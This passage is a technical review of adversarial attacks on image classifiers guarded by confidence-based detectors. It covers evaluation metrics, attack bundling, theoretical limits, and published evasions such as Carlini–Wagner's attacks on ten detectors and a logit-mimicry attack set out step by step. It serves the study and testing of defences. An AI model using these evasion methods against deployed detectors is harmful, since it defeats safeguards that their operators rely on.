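They tested these choices on SVHN against a network trained to be unsure about altered images, at a clean acceptance rate of 99%. The last column is roughly the share of test images that became accepted mistakes:

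| Starting point | Backtracking | Steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | No | 300 | 2.6% |
| Unaltered image | Yes | 200 | 5.0% |
| Unaltered image | Yes | 1,000 | 22.8% |
| Unaltered image | Yes | 2,000 | 23.3% |
| Random | Yes | 2,000 | 5.2% |

About 2% of the clean images that passed the detector were already misclassified, and the attack without backtracking raised the error rate almost no further. Its 300 steps took about as much computation as 200 steps with backtracking, which evaluates the network an extra time in each round. The error rose sharply only when the attack used backtracking, started from the unaltered image and ran for at least 1,000 steps. The comparison doesn't include a 1,000-step run without backtracking, so it can't fully separate the effect of backtracking from that of more steps, but going from 60 to 300 steps without backtracking made no difference.

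The starting point probably mattered because training had made this network's probabilities almost flat near the edge of the permitted region, so a search starting there had little gradient to follow. The search was much less sensitive on a network trained with ordinary PGD attacks, where 40 steps from the unaltered image gave an error of 38.4% and 2,000 steps gave 50.1%. An attack that works well on one defence may therefore badly underestimate the error of another.

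All these methods search for the highest confidence, which suits attacks on detectors that only require a minimum confidence. If a detector also flags unusual scores, an attacker may do better by imitating the scores of unaltered images.

### Measuring the result

The simplest measure is the undetected rate, but a defender could reduce it to zero by rejecting every input. Evaluations therefore also need to report how often the detector rejects ordinary users' inputs.

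A success–failure curve, which Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot introduced with MaxConfidence, plots the success rate on the vertical axis and the failure rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold τ. The success rate is the share of all unaltered images that the classifier gets right and the detector accepts. The failure rate is the undetected rate. Raising τ never increases either rate. For example, a classifier might have a success rate of 90% and a failure rate of 80% at a threshold of 0.5, but rates of 70% and 10% at a threshold of 0.99. Whether the second setting is better depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than a refusal to answer. A good defence has a curve close to the upper left corner. A weak attack also moves the curve to the left, because it finds fewer failures.

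Stutz and colleagues instead combined mistakes and rejections in one figure at a fixed threshold. Their confidence-thresholded robust error is

RErr(τ) = (number of test images with an accepted mistake within ε) / (number of test images with any accepted version within ε)

In symbols, with c for confidence, f for the classifier's answer and 1[…] equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, this is

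RErr(τ) = Σₙ max{ 1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ } / Σₙ max{ 1[c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The maximum in the numerator counts as 0 if no version of the image passes. The versions include the unaltered image (δ = 0), so the measure includes ordinary mistakes that the detector accepts. At τ = 0 every image passes, so the formula gives the usual robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

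Suppose 990 of 1,000 test images have at least one version that passes the detector, and 300 have a version that is an accepted mistake. The robust error is 300/990, or 30.3%, close to the undetected rate of 30%. The two can differ widely at a very strict threshold. If only ten images have a version that passes and five of those can become accepted mistakes, the robust error is 50% but the undetected rate is 0.5%. The robust error measures how far a user can trust an accepted answer, and the undetected rate measures how often the attacker succeeds.

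Both formulas assume that someone has found the worst permitted version of each image. No single search does this reliably, so researchers run several attacks, and how they combine the results greatly affects the measured success rate. Goodfellow gives an example with two images and two attacks. The first attack fools the classifier only on the first image, and the second only on the second. Each has a success rate of 50%, so a table that gives only the best attack's rate would show 50%. But an attacker who tries both on each image succeeds every time. With a hundred images and a hundred attacks, each of which works on only one image and a different one each time, the table would show 1%, although an attacker who tried them all would still succeed on every image.

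The better method, which Goodfellow calls attack bundling, is to run every attack on every image, keep the best result for each image, and only then compute the rate. For a confidence-based detector, the best result is the wrong answer with the highest confidence. Stutz and colleagues scored their SVHN experiments this way in 2020, using seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. Against the network trained to be unsure, the strongest single run gave a robust error of 23.6%, while taking the worst case for each image gave 39.1%. For a network trained with ordinary PGD attacks, the figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%.

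Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many images before using one. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can do this in private, but one who has to query a live service may lose their account after a few rejected attempts. An attacker who sees the starting image only moments before the attack may have time for just one search. The worst case is still the right figure for a defender who claims that no accepted mistakes exist within the budget.

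### Attacks that disturb only the confidence

An attacker can also disrupt a confidence threshold without changing any of the model's answers, so its accuracy stays the same. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence in its correct answers and raises its confidence in its wrong ones. In one example, an image classifier labeled both a tank and a pair of binoculars "tank", and the attack made it more confident about the binoculars. With the largest image changes tested, which were still very small, about 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong.

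An attack on a model's confidence can harm a business that acts only on confident predictions. The paper's example is a lender that approves the applicants its model rates as most certain to repay. If the attack raises the model's confidence in its existing mistakes, the lender will approve more people who default. If it lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions, the lender will turn away good customers.

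The altered images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the attack doesn't cause any of the mistakes. The measures above also capture only part of the damage. The confidence-thresholded robust error includes wrong answers that the attack pushes above the threshold but not correct answers that it pushes below, even though the user loses a valid result.

### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

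When an attack finds few accepted mistakes, either the defence is strong or the search is poor. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to tell which. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then check whether the same attack can find it. They compare this to a unit test, which checks one part of a program on a problem with a known answer.

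The test builds a new two-class problem around each clean image. It samples some points well inside the permitted region and others exactly at distance ε. It keeps all the network's layers except the last, which it replaces with one trained to put the clean image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in the other. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every outer point is a permitted change that switches the answer. Otherwise, the test skips that image. The researchers then run the attack on the modified network and score it by how often it finds any switch. An attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

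A score means little if the planted examples are easy to find, so the test also includes a random search over about as many points as the attack uses. A strong attack should do much better. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, in which the new boundary lies close to the outer points, and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack never reaches that level, or if random search succeeds just as often, the evaluation isn't reliable.

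Detectors require two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must also accept the outer points, which guarantees that an undetected switch exists. But the detector was designed for a different classification problem and might accept nearly everything in the new one, so an attack that ignored the detector could pass the test. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find a switch that the detector rejects. Only an attack that accounts for the detector should do well on both versions.

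Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to 13 published defences, including three detectors set to a false alarm rate of 5%. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the tests. One detector examined activity inside the network, but the original attack on it had targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a PGD attack that also made the internal activity resemble that of an unattacked image. The new attack scored 0.99 and cut the defence's reported accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

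The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's answer rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test couldn't expose this because the new classifier labels every image correctly before the attack. In the other, the test was too easy, with random search succeeding more than 75% of the time. The test also erred in the opposite direction. For four defences, a later attack broke the defence but still scored below 0.95. A low score is a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but an attack that scores high may still miss adversarial examples.

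The test needs some care when the detector is a plain confidence threshold. Such a detector normally uses the same class probabilities as the classifier, but the test replaces the classifier's last layer and leaves the detector unchanged. The attack would then have to switch the new two-class answer while keeping the original network's confidence high, which is a different task from maximising the probability of one wrong class. Zimmermann and colleagues advise researchers to design their own version of the test when a defence doesn't fit the standard one.

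A simpler check is to remove the budget. Zimmermann and colleagues list an attack's failure even with unlimited changes as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. Without a budget, an attacker can replace a picture of a frog with an ordinary picture of a truck that the classifier labels with high confidence, and the standard score counts this as an undetected mistake. The undetected rate should therefore reach 100%, and a search that falls short has missed an available solution. People would also call the picture a truck, so passing this check shows only that the search can reach high confidence.

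## The argument that high confidence forces a change of true label

According to one simple argument, the images that get past a confidence-based detector are not mistakes at all. Take an attacker who starts from a picture of a frog:

1. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier's confidence is at least τ.
2. To get past the detector, the attacker must therefore make the classifier give some other class, such as "truck", a probability of at least τ.
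3. The classifier gives a class that much probability only if the image truly belongs to it.
4. So the altered image really shows a truck, and the classifier is right.

The first step describes the detector, and the second follows from it. Everything else depends on the third step, which claims that f(x′) = O(x′) whenever the confidence at x′ is at least τ. Any image that breaks this rule is one that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Assuming that no such image exists is nearly the same as assuming that the detector works, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the detector. The argument does imply that accepted images should look like the target class, which people can check.

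Even if the argument is right, the standard score will still count "truck" as a mistake, because it uses the original label, "frog".

The third step can be false even if the classifier is well calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if about 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. But calibration is an average over ordinary images, and an attacker doesn't pick images at random. If one ordinary image in a million produced a confident mistake, calibration would barely change, yet the attacker needs only one such image within the budget. A probability of 0.99 also allows a 1% chance of error, so a more accurate version of the third step is that the image belongs to the class with a probability of at least τ.

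The third step also covers images that show nothing recognisable. If the detector accepts one of these as a truck, the step is false.

### An example with two bell curves

A small example shows the argument working, and one extra input is enough to break it. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and a single number x describes each data point. In class A, x follows a bell curve centred on −2. In class B, it follows one centred on +2, and both curves have a variance of 1. The log-odds of B, meaning the logarithm of B's probability divided by A's, are

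ln( P(B | x) / P(A | x) ) = [ (x + 2)² − (x − 2)² ] / 2 = 4x

A perfect model would use these log-odds. An attacker who starts at x = −2, where B has a probability of 0.0003, has to move a distance of 2 to reach the boundary at x = 0. To reach a confidence of 0.99, the log-odds must be ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, which puts x at about 1.15, a move of 3.15. At that position, 99% of the data points belong to class B, so the third step holds. An attacker with a budget of 2.5 could change the model's answer but couldn't reach the confidence needed to pass the detector.

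Now add a second number, z, which is 0 in all the data and has no bearing on the class. Suppose a learned model uses log-odds of 4x + 40z. On ordinary data it gives exactly the same answers and confidences as the perfect model, so no test on unaltered points can tell them apart. But an attacker can now leave x alone and change z:

| Point | x | z | Distance moved | True probability of B | Learned model's probability of B |
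|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| On the boundary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confident, by changing x | 1.15 | 0 | 3.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Confident, by changing z | −2 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.0003 | 0.99 |

The attacker can reach 0.99 confidence in a tenth of the distance by changing z, and the point still belongs to class A. An attack that follows the gradient would also change z almost entirely, since its shortest route to 0.99 changes x by only 0.03.

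A stricter threshold τ wouldn't help much. At τ = 0.99, the detector accepts about 82% of correctly classified ordinary points. Raising τ to 0.9999 would cut that to 39%, but the attacker would only need to increase z from 0.315 to 0.43.

### Why a trained model might respond to something irrelevant

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains how a trained network can end up sensitive to useless inputs, so a weight of 40 on such an input is less contrived than it may look. Training starts from random weights and adjusts each first-layer weight by an amount proportional to the input it multiplies. If an input is always zero in the training data, its weights keep their random starting values, because nothing in the data pushes them towards zero.

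Melamed and colleagues studied networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They assumed that the data vary only in some directions, as the points in the example vary only along x. If there are enough unused directions compared with the number of units, then with high probability a small change along the unused directions flips the network's answer. Many small weights can add up to this effect. If the L2 size of an attacker's change is limited, 1,600 irrelevant inputs with weights of 1 are as useful as one input with a weight of 40, because the square root of 1,600 is 40.

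The theorem covers only a change of answer, not high confidence, although its proof suggests that going further in the same direction would also raise confidence. Real images also fit the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation among images, so the other directions contain little variation but still some. Melamed and colleagues also showed that the problem partly results from how people train networks. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the network more robust in the unused directions.

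### Conditions under which confident mistakes cannot exist

A model could avoid the problem with z if it became unsure whenever an input was unlike its training data. Gal and Smith (2018) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They count an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it with high probability, so the theorem concerns the mistakes that a confidence-based detector would accept.

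The argument's main example is a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. Suppose half of these networks compute the log-odds of B as 4x + 40z and the other half as 4x − 40z. Both kinds fit the training data equally well because z is always 0 in that data. At x = −2 and z = 0.315, the first kind gives B a probability of 0.99 and the second kind gives it almost zero. The average is about 0.495, so the model has little confidence in either class and the detector rejects the point.

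The theorem needs two conditions. First, the model must treat inputs alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect the class, such as a small shift of the picture. Second, its uncertainty must be high everywhere except close to the training examples and their transformed copies. For two classes, the proof then runs as follows:

1. The ideal model gives every training example's correct class a probability of 1.
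2. Its output changes continuously, so each training example has a neighbourhood in which the correct class keeps a probability above τ.
3. By the second condition, the confidence is below τ everywhere outside these neighbourhoods.
4. Any input that the detector accepts therefore lies in one of the neighbourhoods, and the model gives it the label of the training example at the centre.

The first condition keeps the model useful. In the problem with two concentric spheres, a rotation-invariant model can classify every point on both spheres from one training point on each. An ideal Bayesian network without this invariance would be confident only near its training points, so it would make no confident mistakes but would reject almost every input.

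The second condition requires the model to be uncertain wherever it lacks data. This leaves little room for confident mistakes, so the condition assumes most of what the theorem sets out to prove. The proof also assumes that the true label is constant within each neighbourhood. If the ground-truth boundary crossed a neighbourhood, the model could be confidently wrong on the far side, unless the training examples and their transformed copies already covered that side. Gal and Smith state that theirs is not an existence proof, and they leave it to experiments to show whether real networks come close to the ideal.

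Their own results were mixed. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that researchers regard as the most accurate way to choose the networks in the average. On artificial images of three digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, an attack changed an ordinary network's answers on 97% of images and the HMC network's answers on 32%. Random noise of the same size changed 23% of the HMC network's answers, so the attack did only slightly better than noise.

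HMC is too slow for large networks. A faster method called dropout, which switches off units at random to imitate a collection of networks, left "holes" far from the data where the model's confidence was wrongly high. Gal and Smith searched for these holes and found meaningless images that the model classified with a probability above 0.9. The search succeeded about three-quarters of the time, though they generated only 15 images.

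Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, later trained Bayesian networks with HMC and three faster methods, and fairly simple PGD attacks defeated all of them. Detectors that used the networks' uncertainty failed even when the attack aimed only to change the classifier's answer. Feng and colleagues also reviewed earlier claims that Bayesian networks resist attack, and the apparent robustness disappeared once they corrected errors in the code.

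The attack in Gal and Smith's HMC experiment may also have been too weak, because it drew a new network from the collection for each gradient step. Feng and colleagues recommend computing the gradient of the averaged prediction instead, since averaging the gradients of separate networks generally gives a weaker attack. None of this contradicts the theorem, because the networks that failed evidently did not meet its conditions.

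### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of ordinary ReLU networks rises in places where it should fall. Multiplying almost any input x by a larger and larger number α makes the network's confidence in some class approach 1.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As α grows, the input moves outward along a straight line. It can't keep entering new regions forever, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows linearly with α. If there are two classes and the gap is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and almost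 exactly 1 at α = 100. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network.

To lower the network's confidence, some detectors divide all the logits by a constant before applying the softmax. An input can still reach the same confidence, but it has to move farther. A radial basis function network avoids this problem because it computes its scores from the distances between an input and stored examples, and the scores approach zero as the distances grow. Far from the data, it gives all K classes a probability of about 1/K.

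The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested whether high confidence persists within that range. They scaled up random noise images until the networks were 99.9% confident, then set any out-of-range pixel values to the nearest permitted value. On each of four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

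They also tried to fix the problem by training networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise that an attacker had altered to raise the confidence. The table gives the average confidence on CIFAR-10, where a network with no preference among the ten classes would score 10%:

| Images | Ordinary training | Trained to be unsure about noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 95% | 95% |
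| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |
| Test images altered by PGD | 100% | 63% |

The altered noise looked nothing like any of the ten classes, yet the ordinary network classified it with very high confidence, so the third step of the argument is false for that network. The new training almost entirely fixed the problem for noise, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but it did much less for altered test images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of unaltered images, the detector still accepted 59% of the altered ones. Low confidence far from the data is not enough, because an attack with a small budget stays close to a real image.

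### Adding a check on the image itself

Confidence compares the classes with each other and ignores whether the image is plausible. In the example with two bell curves, a detector could have rejected the altered point because z was never 0.315 in the data. A class-conditional generative model can in principle make this check. It estimates how likely the image would be under each class. If all the classes are equally common, the model picks the class under which the image is most likely, and the detector rejects any image that is unlikely under every class.

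Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even a nearly perfect model of this kind can make confident mistakes that the detector accepts. In their counterexample, the data lie in many dimensions, at different distances from a centre:

- Points in class A almost all lie in a thin shell, between distances 1 and 1 + Δ. A small share lie in the inner ball, at distances below 1.
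- Points in class B almost all lie between distances 2 and 3. A far smaller share lie in the inner ball.
- The model is exactly right about class B. For class A, it spreads the points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ, instead of giving the inner ball its proper share.

Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and Δ is 0.1. Let one in a thousand points of class A, and one in a million points of class B, lie in the inner ball. A point there is then a thousand times as likely to belong to A as to B. But in 1,000 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the inner ball takes up less than one part in 10⁴¹ of the larger one. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to an A point being in the inner ball, and it confidently classifies any point there as B.

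The attacker takes a point from the shell and moves it inward by at most 0.1. The moved point still belongs to class A with a probability of 99.9%, but the model gives class B a probability close to 1. The detector doesn't reject the moved point, because the model assigns it a higher likelihood than the original. The attack works on almost every point in class A, which makes up half the data.

The model is wrong only on the rare points in the inner ball, so its average error is very low, and adding dimensions can make it as low as one likes. Yet nearly all the points in class A are within reach of the region where the model is wrong. A low average error therefore can't guarantee the third step.

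The counterexample is artificial, so Fetaya and colleagues also attacked real generative models. One attack was a version of Carlini–Wagner that also tried to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.13, it produced undetected mistakes on only 3% to 6% of images. The other, the boundary attack, starts from a real image of the target class and moves towards the original, keeping only changes that the model still assigns to the target class and the detector still accepts. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on none of the MNIST images, where the L2 budget was 1.5. Nobody judged the altered images, but a change of 0.13 is about half the average for DeepFool in 2017, so the CIFAR-10 images almost certainly kept their true labels.

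To explain the difference, they gradually blended pairs of real images from different classes. The MNIST detector rejected at least some of the blends for 99.5% of the pairs. The CIFAR-10 detector accepted every blend, although it rejected 21% of real test images. The boundary attack could therefore move from one class to the other through accepted images alone.

A photograph's likelihood depends mostly on details such as the background and very little on its class. For ten classes, a log-likelihood lead of 14 is enough for a confidence of 0.99999, while the log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this explanation by putting MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but the blended images behaved like those from CIFAR-10.

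### What a working detector would imply

None of these results rules out a detector that makes the third step true for small changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. This result challenges many researchers' assumption that rejecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly.

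In his definition, a classifier with a detector is robust on an image x with label y if it accepts x and answers y, and if for every altered version within ε it either answers y or rejects. The slow classifier receives an image x̂, which may have been altered, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, give the answer that comes with it.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and give the answer for that image.
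3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its answer must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is sure to find an image the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. The search might find a different image x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, its answer must again be y.

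A similar construction works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a slow detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. If an altered image x̂ at distance ε from x passed this check with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But that image is also within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier must label it y.

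Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Miller and colleagues (2019), for example, reported CIFAR-10 results equivalent to at least 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The results for Hendrycks and Gimpel's early detector implied 76% on ImageNet, where the best known result was 30%.

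Either these papers contain an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or their attacks were too weak. Most did not include an adaptive attack, and later attacks broke several of the detectors. The implied classifier is slow, so a third possibility is that robust classification is easier with unlimited computing time. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence suggests that robust classification is limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power.

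His result makes the third step of the argument look implausible for ordinary classifiers. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 95% of unaltered images, and its detector accepts 99% of those. If the third step held within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and no change that small altered a true label, the classifier and detector together would be robust on about 94% of images. By his result, there would then be a slow classifier with about 94% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2022 the best result without extra training data was about 79%. Classifiers have improved since, and some true labels do change at 8/255, so the gap is probably smaller now.

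The assumption about true labels matters because Tramèr's definition, like the standard score, compares every answer with the original label y. If the image has really changed class, a correct answer counts as a failure. In the example of the two bell curves, with a budget of 4 and a threshold of 0.99, an attacker can move about 80% of points to where the perfect model confidently gives the other class. The definition counts all of these answers as failures, although each is at least 99% likely to be right.

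One of the 14 papers, by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), tested an MNIST detector with a budget this large. The L2 budget was 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The attacker could often submit that other image, and a detector that accepts ordinary digits would accept it. The reported figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 74%, which is hard to believe if every such swap counts as a failure. The attack probably missed easy solutions.

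Replacing y with the altered image's true label would remove these false failures, but the proof would no longer work for large budgets. Suppose the perfect model receives a point at x = −0.5, which probably belongs to class A, and the detector rejects it. With a budget of 4, the slow classifier searches up to a distance of 2 and may find the accepted point at x = 1.2, whose correct answer is B. It would then answer B for the original point, which is probably wrong.

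*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes a measure that leaves out images whose true class has changed, but someone would first have to identify those images.

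## Ordinary classifiers: detectors evaded with the true label unchanged

If a detector accepted the label "truck" only for images of trucks, it would reject every picture of a frog that the classifier calls a truck. Tramèr's theorem makes such a detector unlikely for an ordinary classifier, meaning one not trained to resist attacks. Researchers have also attacked published detectors directly, looking for misclassified images that the detectors accept.

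### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Three were separate neural networks trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. The others checked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal activity, or tested whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

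They tested the detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An uninformed attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A fully informed attacker has a copy of it. A partly informed attacker knows how the detector works and how the defender trained it, but has no copy. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and hopes the same images evade the real detector.

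Several detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. One, which used the classifier's inner layers, detected 99% of images from two weak attacks, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it detected 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

A fully informed attacker needs an objective that covers both the classifier and the detector. For detectors that were separate networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one with an extra class, "attacked". The score of the extra class was

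s = (d + 1) × m

where m is the classifier's largest logit and d is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. Suppose m is 10. If d is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins. If d is −0.2, it scores 8 and the classifier's answer stands. The attacker then runs the usual Carlini–Wagner attack on the merged network with "truck" as the target class. Any image that the merged network labels "truck" has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

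This objective worked badly against a detector based on dropout, which still caught 60% of the attacked images. The detector runs the classifier 30 times, switching off different random units each time, and rejects the image if the class probabilities vary too much. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits, which kept the attack from balancing well between fooling the network and keeping the change small.

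They then built a set of networks, each with a different fixed choice of units switched off, and searched for an image that every one of them labelled as the target class. When all the networks agree, there is little variation left to detect. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The table shows the average L2 change that a fully informed attacker needed:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
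| None | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| Extra class for attacked images | 2.26 | Less than 5% more |
| Second network that reads the image | 2.31 | Less than 5% more |
| Second network that reads inner layers | – | 0.23 |
| Blurring | No increase | – |
| Variation under dropout | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Similarity to training images | 3.81 | – |

The detector in the last row compares an image's features with those of training images from the class that the classifier predicts. On CIFAR-10 it failed even without an attack designed to evade it, because 80% of attacked images scored higher than the originals. By this measure, a frog image altered so that the classifier labels it "truck" usually resembled the training trucks more than the original resembled the training frogs.

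Partly informed attackers also often succeeded. Against the extra-class detector on MNIST, images made with a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time with an average L2 change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack without the detector.

### Whether those images kept their labels

Carlini and Wagner judged the altered images themselves, without a panel, and reported that the CIFAR-10 images were indistinguishable from the originals for every detector. People who can't tell two images apart will give both the same label, so an invisible change is enough to show that the detector accepted a misclassified image.

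The sizes of the changes support their judgement. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 0.23 is about one brightness step per colour value, and a change of 1.1 is about five. A change of one step seems very unlikely to turn a frog into a truck.

The MNIST results are less conclusive. Carlini and Wagner thought that people would begin to notice an L2 change of 3.81. A visible change need not alter the label, but some digits are close to another class. In the earlier example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, which is an L2 change of at most 4.5, the square root of 20. A few of the altered digits may therefore have changed class, and human judges would be needed to identify them.

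None of the ten detectors was a plain confidence threshold. Carlini and Wagner remarked that an attacker can easily control a network's confidence, and later work on detection started from the same problem. Some of these later detectors treated very high confidence as a warning sign.

### When too much confidence gives the attacker away

An attack that maximizes the classifier's confidence may produce scores that ordinary images never have. *SafetyNet* (2017) reported that attackers faced a trade-off, because the more confident the classifier was in a wrong answer, the more abnormal its internal activity tended to be, which made the image easier to detect.

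The softmax function hides part of this difference. With two classes, a logit gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, and a gap of 50 gives a confidence that rounds to 1. A detector that uses only the confidence can hardly distinguish these cases, but one that uses the logits can. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) calls images with such extreme scores "over-optimised" and proposes rejecting inputs with unusually large logits. This detector depends on ordinary networks sometimes being confidently wrong.

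*The Odds Are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) added random noise to each image and measured how the logits changed. The detector rejects an image if the noise reduces the predicted class's lead over some other class by too much on average. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) cites a reported detection rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained why this test catches the usual attacks. Here is their explanation with invented numbers:

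| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack that maximises confidence | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |

PGD produces a very large lead, much of which disappears under noise. An attack that makes the smallest possible change produces a tiny lead, and noise often restores the original answer. To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise.

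*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector with two tests that were meant to be hard for an adversarial image to pass together. An ordinary photograph usually keeps its predicted label under random noise, but an attacker can change that label in a few gradient steps. The detector therefore adds noise to each image, then runs its own attack on the image and counts the steps until the predicted label changes. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary tends to fail the noise test, while one pushed far past it resists noise but takes too many steps to change.

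The tests used an attacker who knew how the detector worked and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. On ImageNet, at a false alarm rate of 20%, the detector caught at least 49% of attacked images in each of six versions of the attack. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the worst result fell to 26%. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 37% at the 20% rate. Checking an ordinary image took about five seconds on average.

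These results were much better than those of the older detectors Yu and colleagues also tested, which caught almost nothing in the worst case. But half the attacked images still got through, and a system that rejects one ordinary photograph in five would be hard to use. Yu and colleagues also acknowledged that a budget of 0.1 often distorts images visibly, so it is less certain than with a small budget that the labels stayed the same.

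### Copying the scores of ordinary images

Detectors of unusual scores work only if the attacker's images have unusual scores. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this with an attack they called logit mimicry. To pass off a frog as a truck, it works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary images that the classifier labels "truck", and average their logits. Add noise to the same images and average their logits again.
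2. Measure how far the frog's logits are from the first average, and how far the logits of noisy copies of the frog are from the second.
3. Combine the two distances, with a weight of 25% on the first and 75% on the second.
4. Change the pixels with PGD to reduce the combined distance, keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original.

Once the logits look like those of a typical truck, pushing the confidence to an extreme doesn't help the attack. The finished image should also pass a plain confidence threshold, because if its logits match those of an ordinary truck, so does its confidence.

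Hosseini and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 PGD steps each, and more than 99% of the attacked images fooled the classifier. Roth's test, set to reject 5% of ordinary images, detected at most 2.2% of the attacked ones at any noise level, so it was more likely to reject an ordinary image than an attacked one. The test had detected at least 98% of Carlini–Wagner attacks at all but the weakest noise level.

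Tramèr and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack. They matched the logits of one ordinary image from the target class instead of average logits. With the same budget of 8/255, their attack always fooled the classifier, but Roth's detector caught 17% of the images. The detection rate fell to zero when they also matched the logits of noisy copies.

A defender might respond by training a detector on the new attack. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a small neural network that took as input the logits of each image and the average logits of its noisy copies. After training on mimicry images, it caught 62.7% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. They then added the detector's output to the attacker's objective, and the detection rate dropped to 1.7%.

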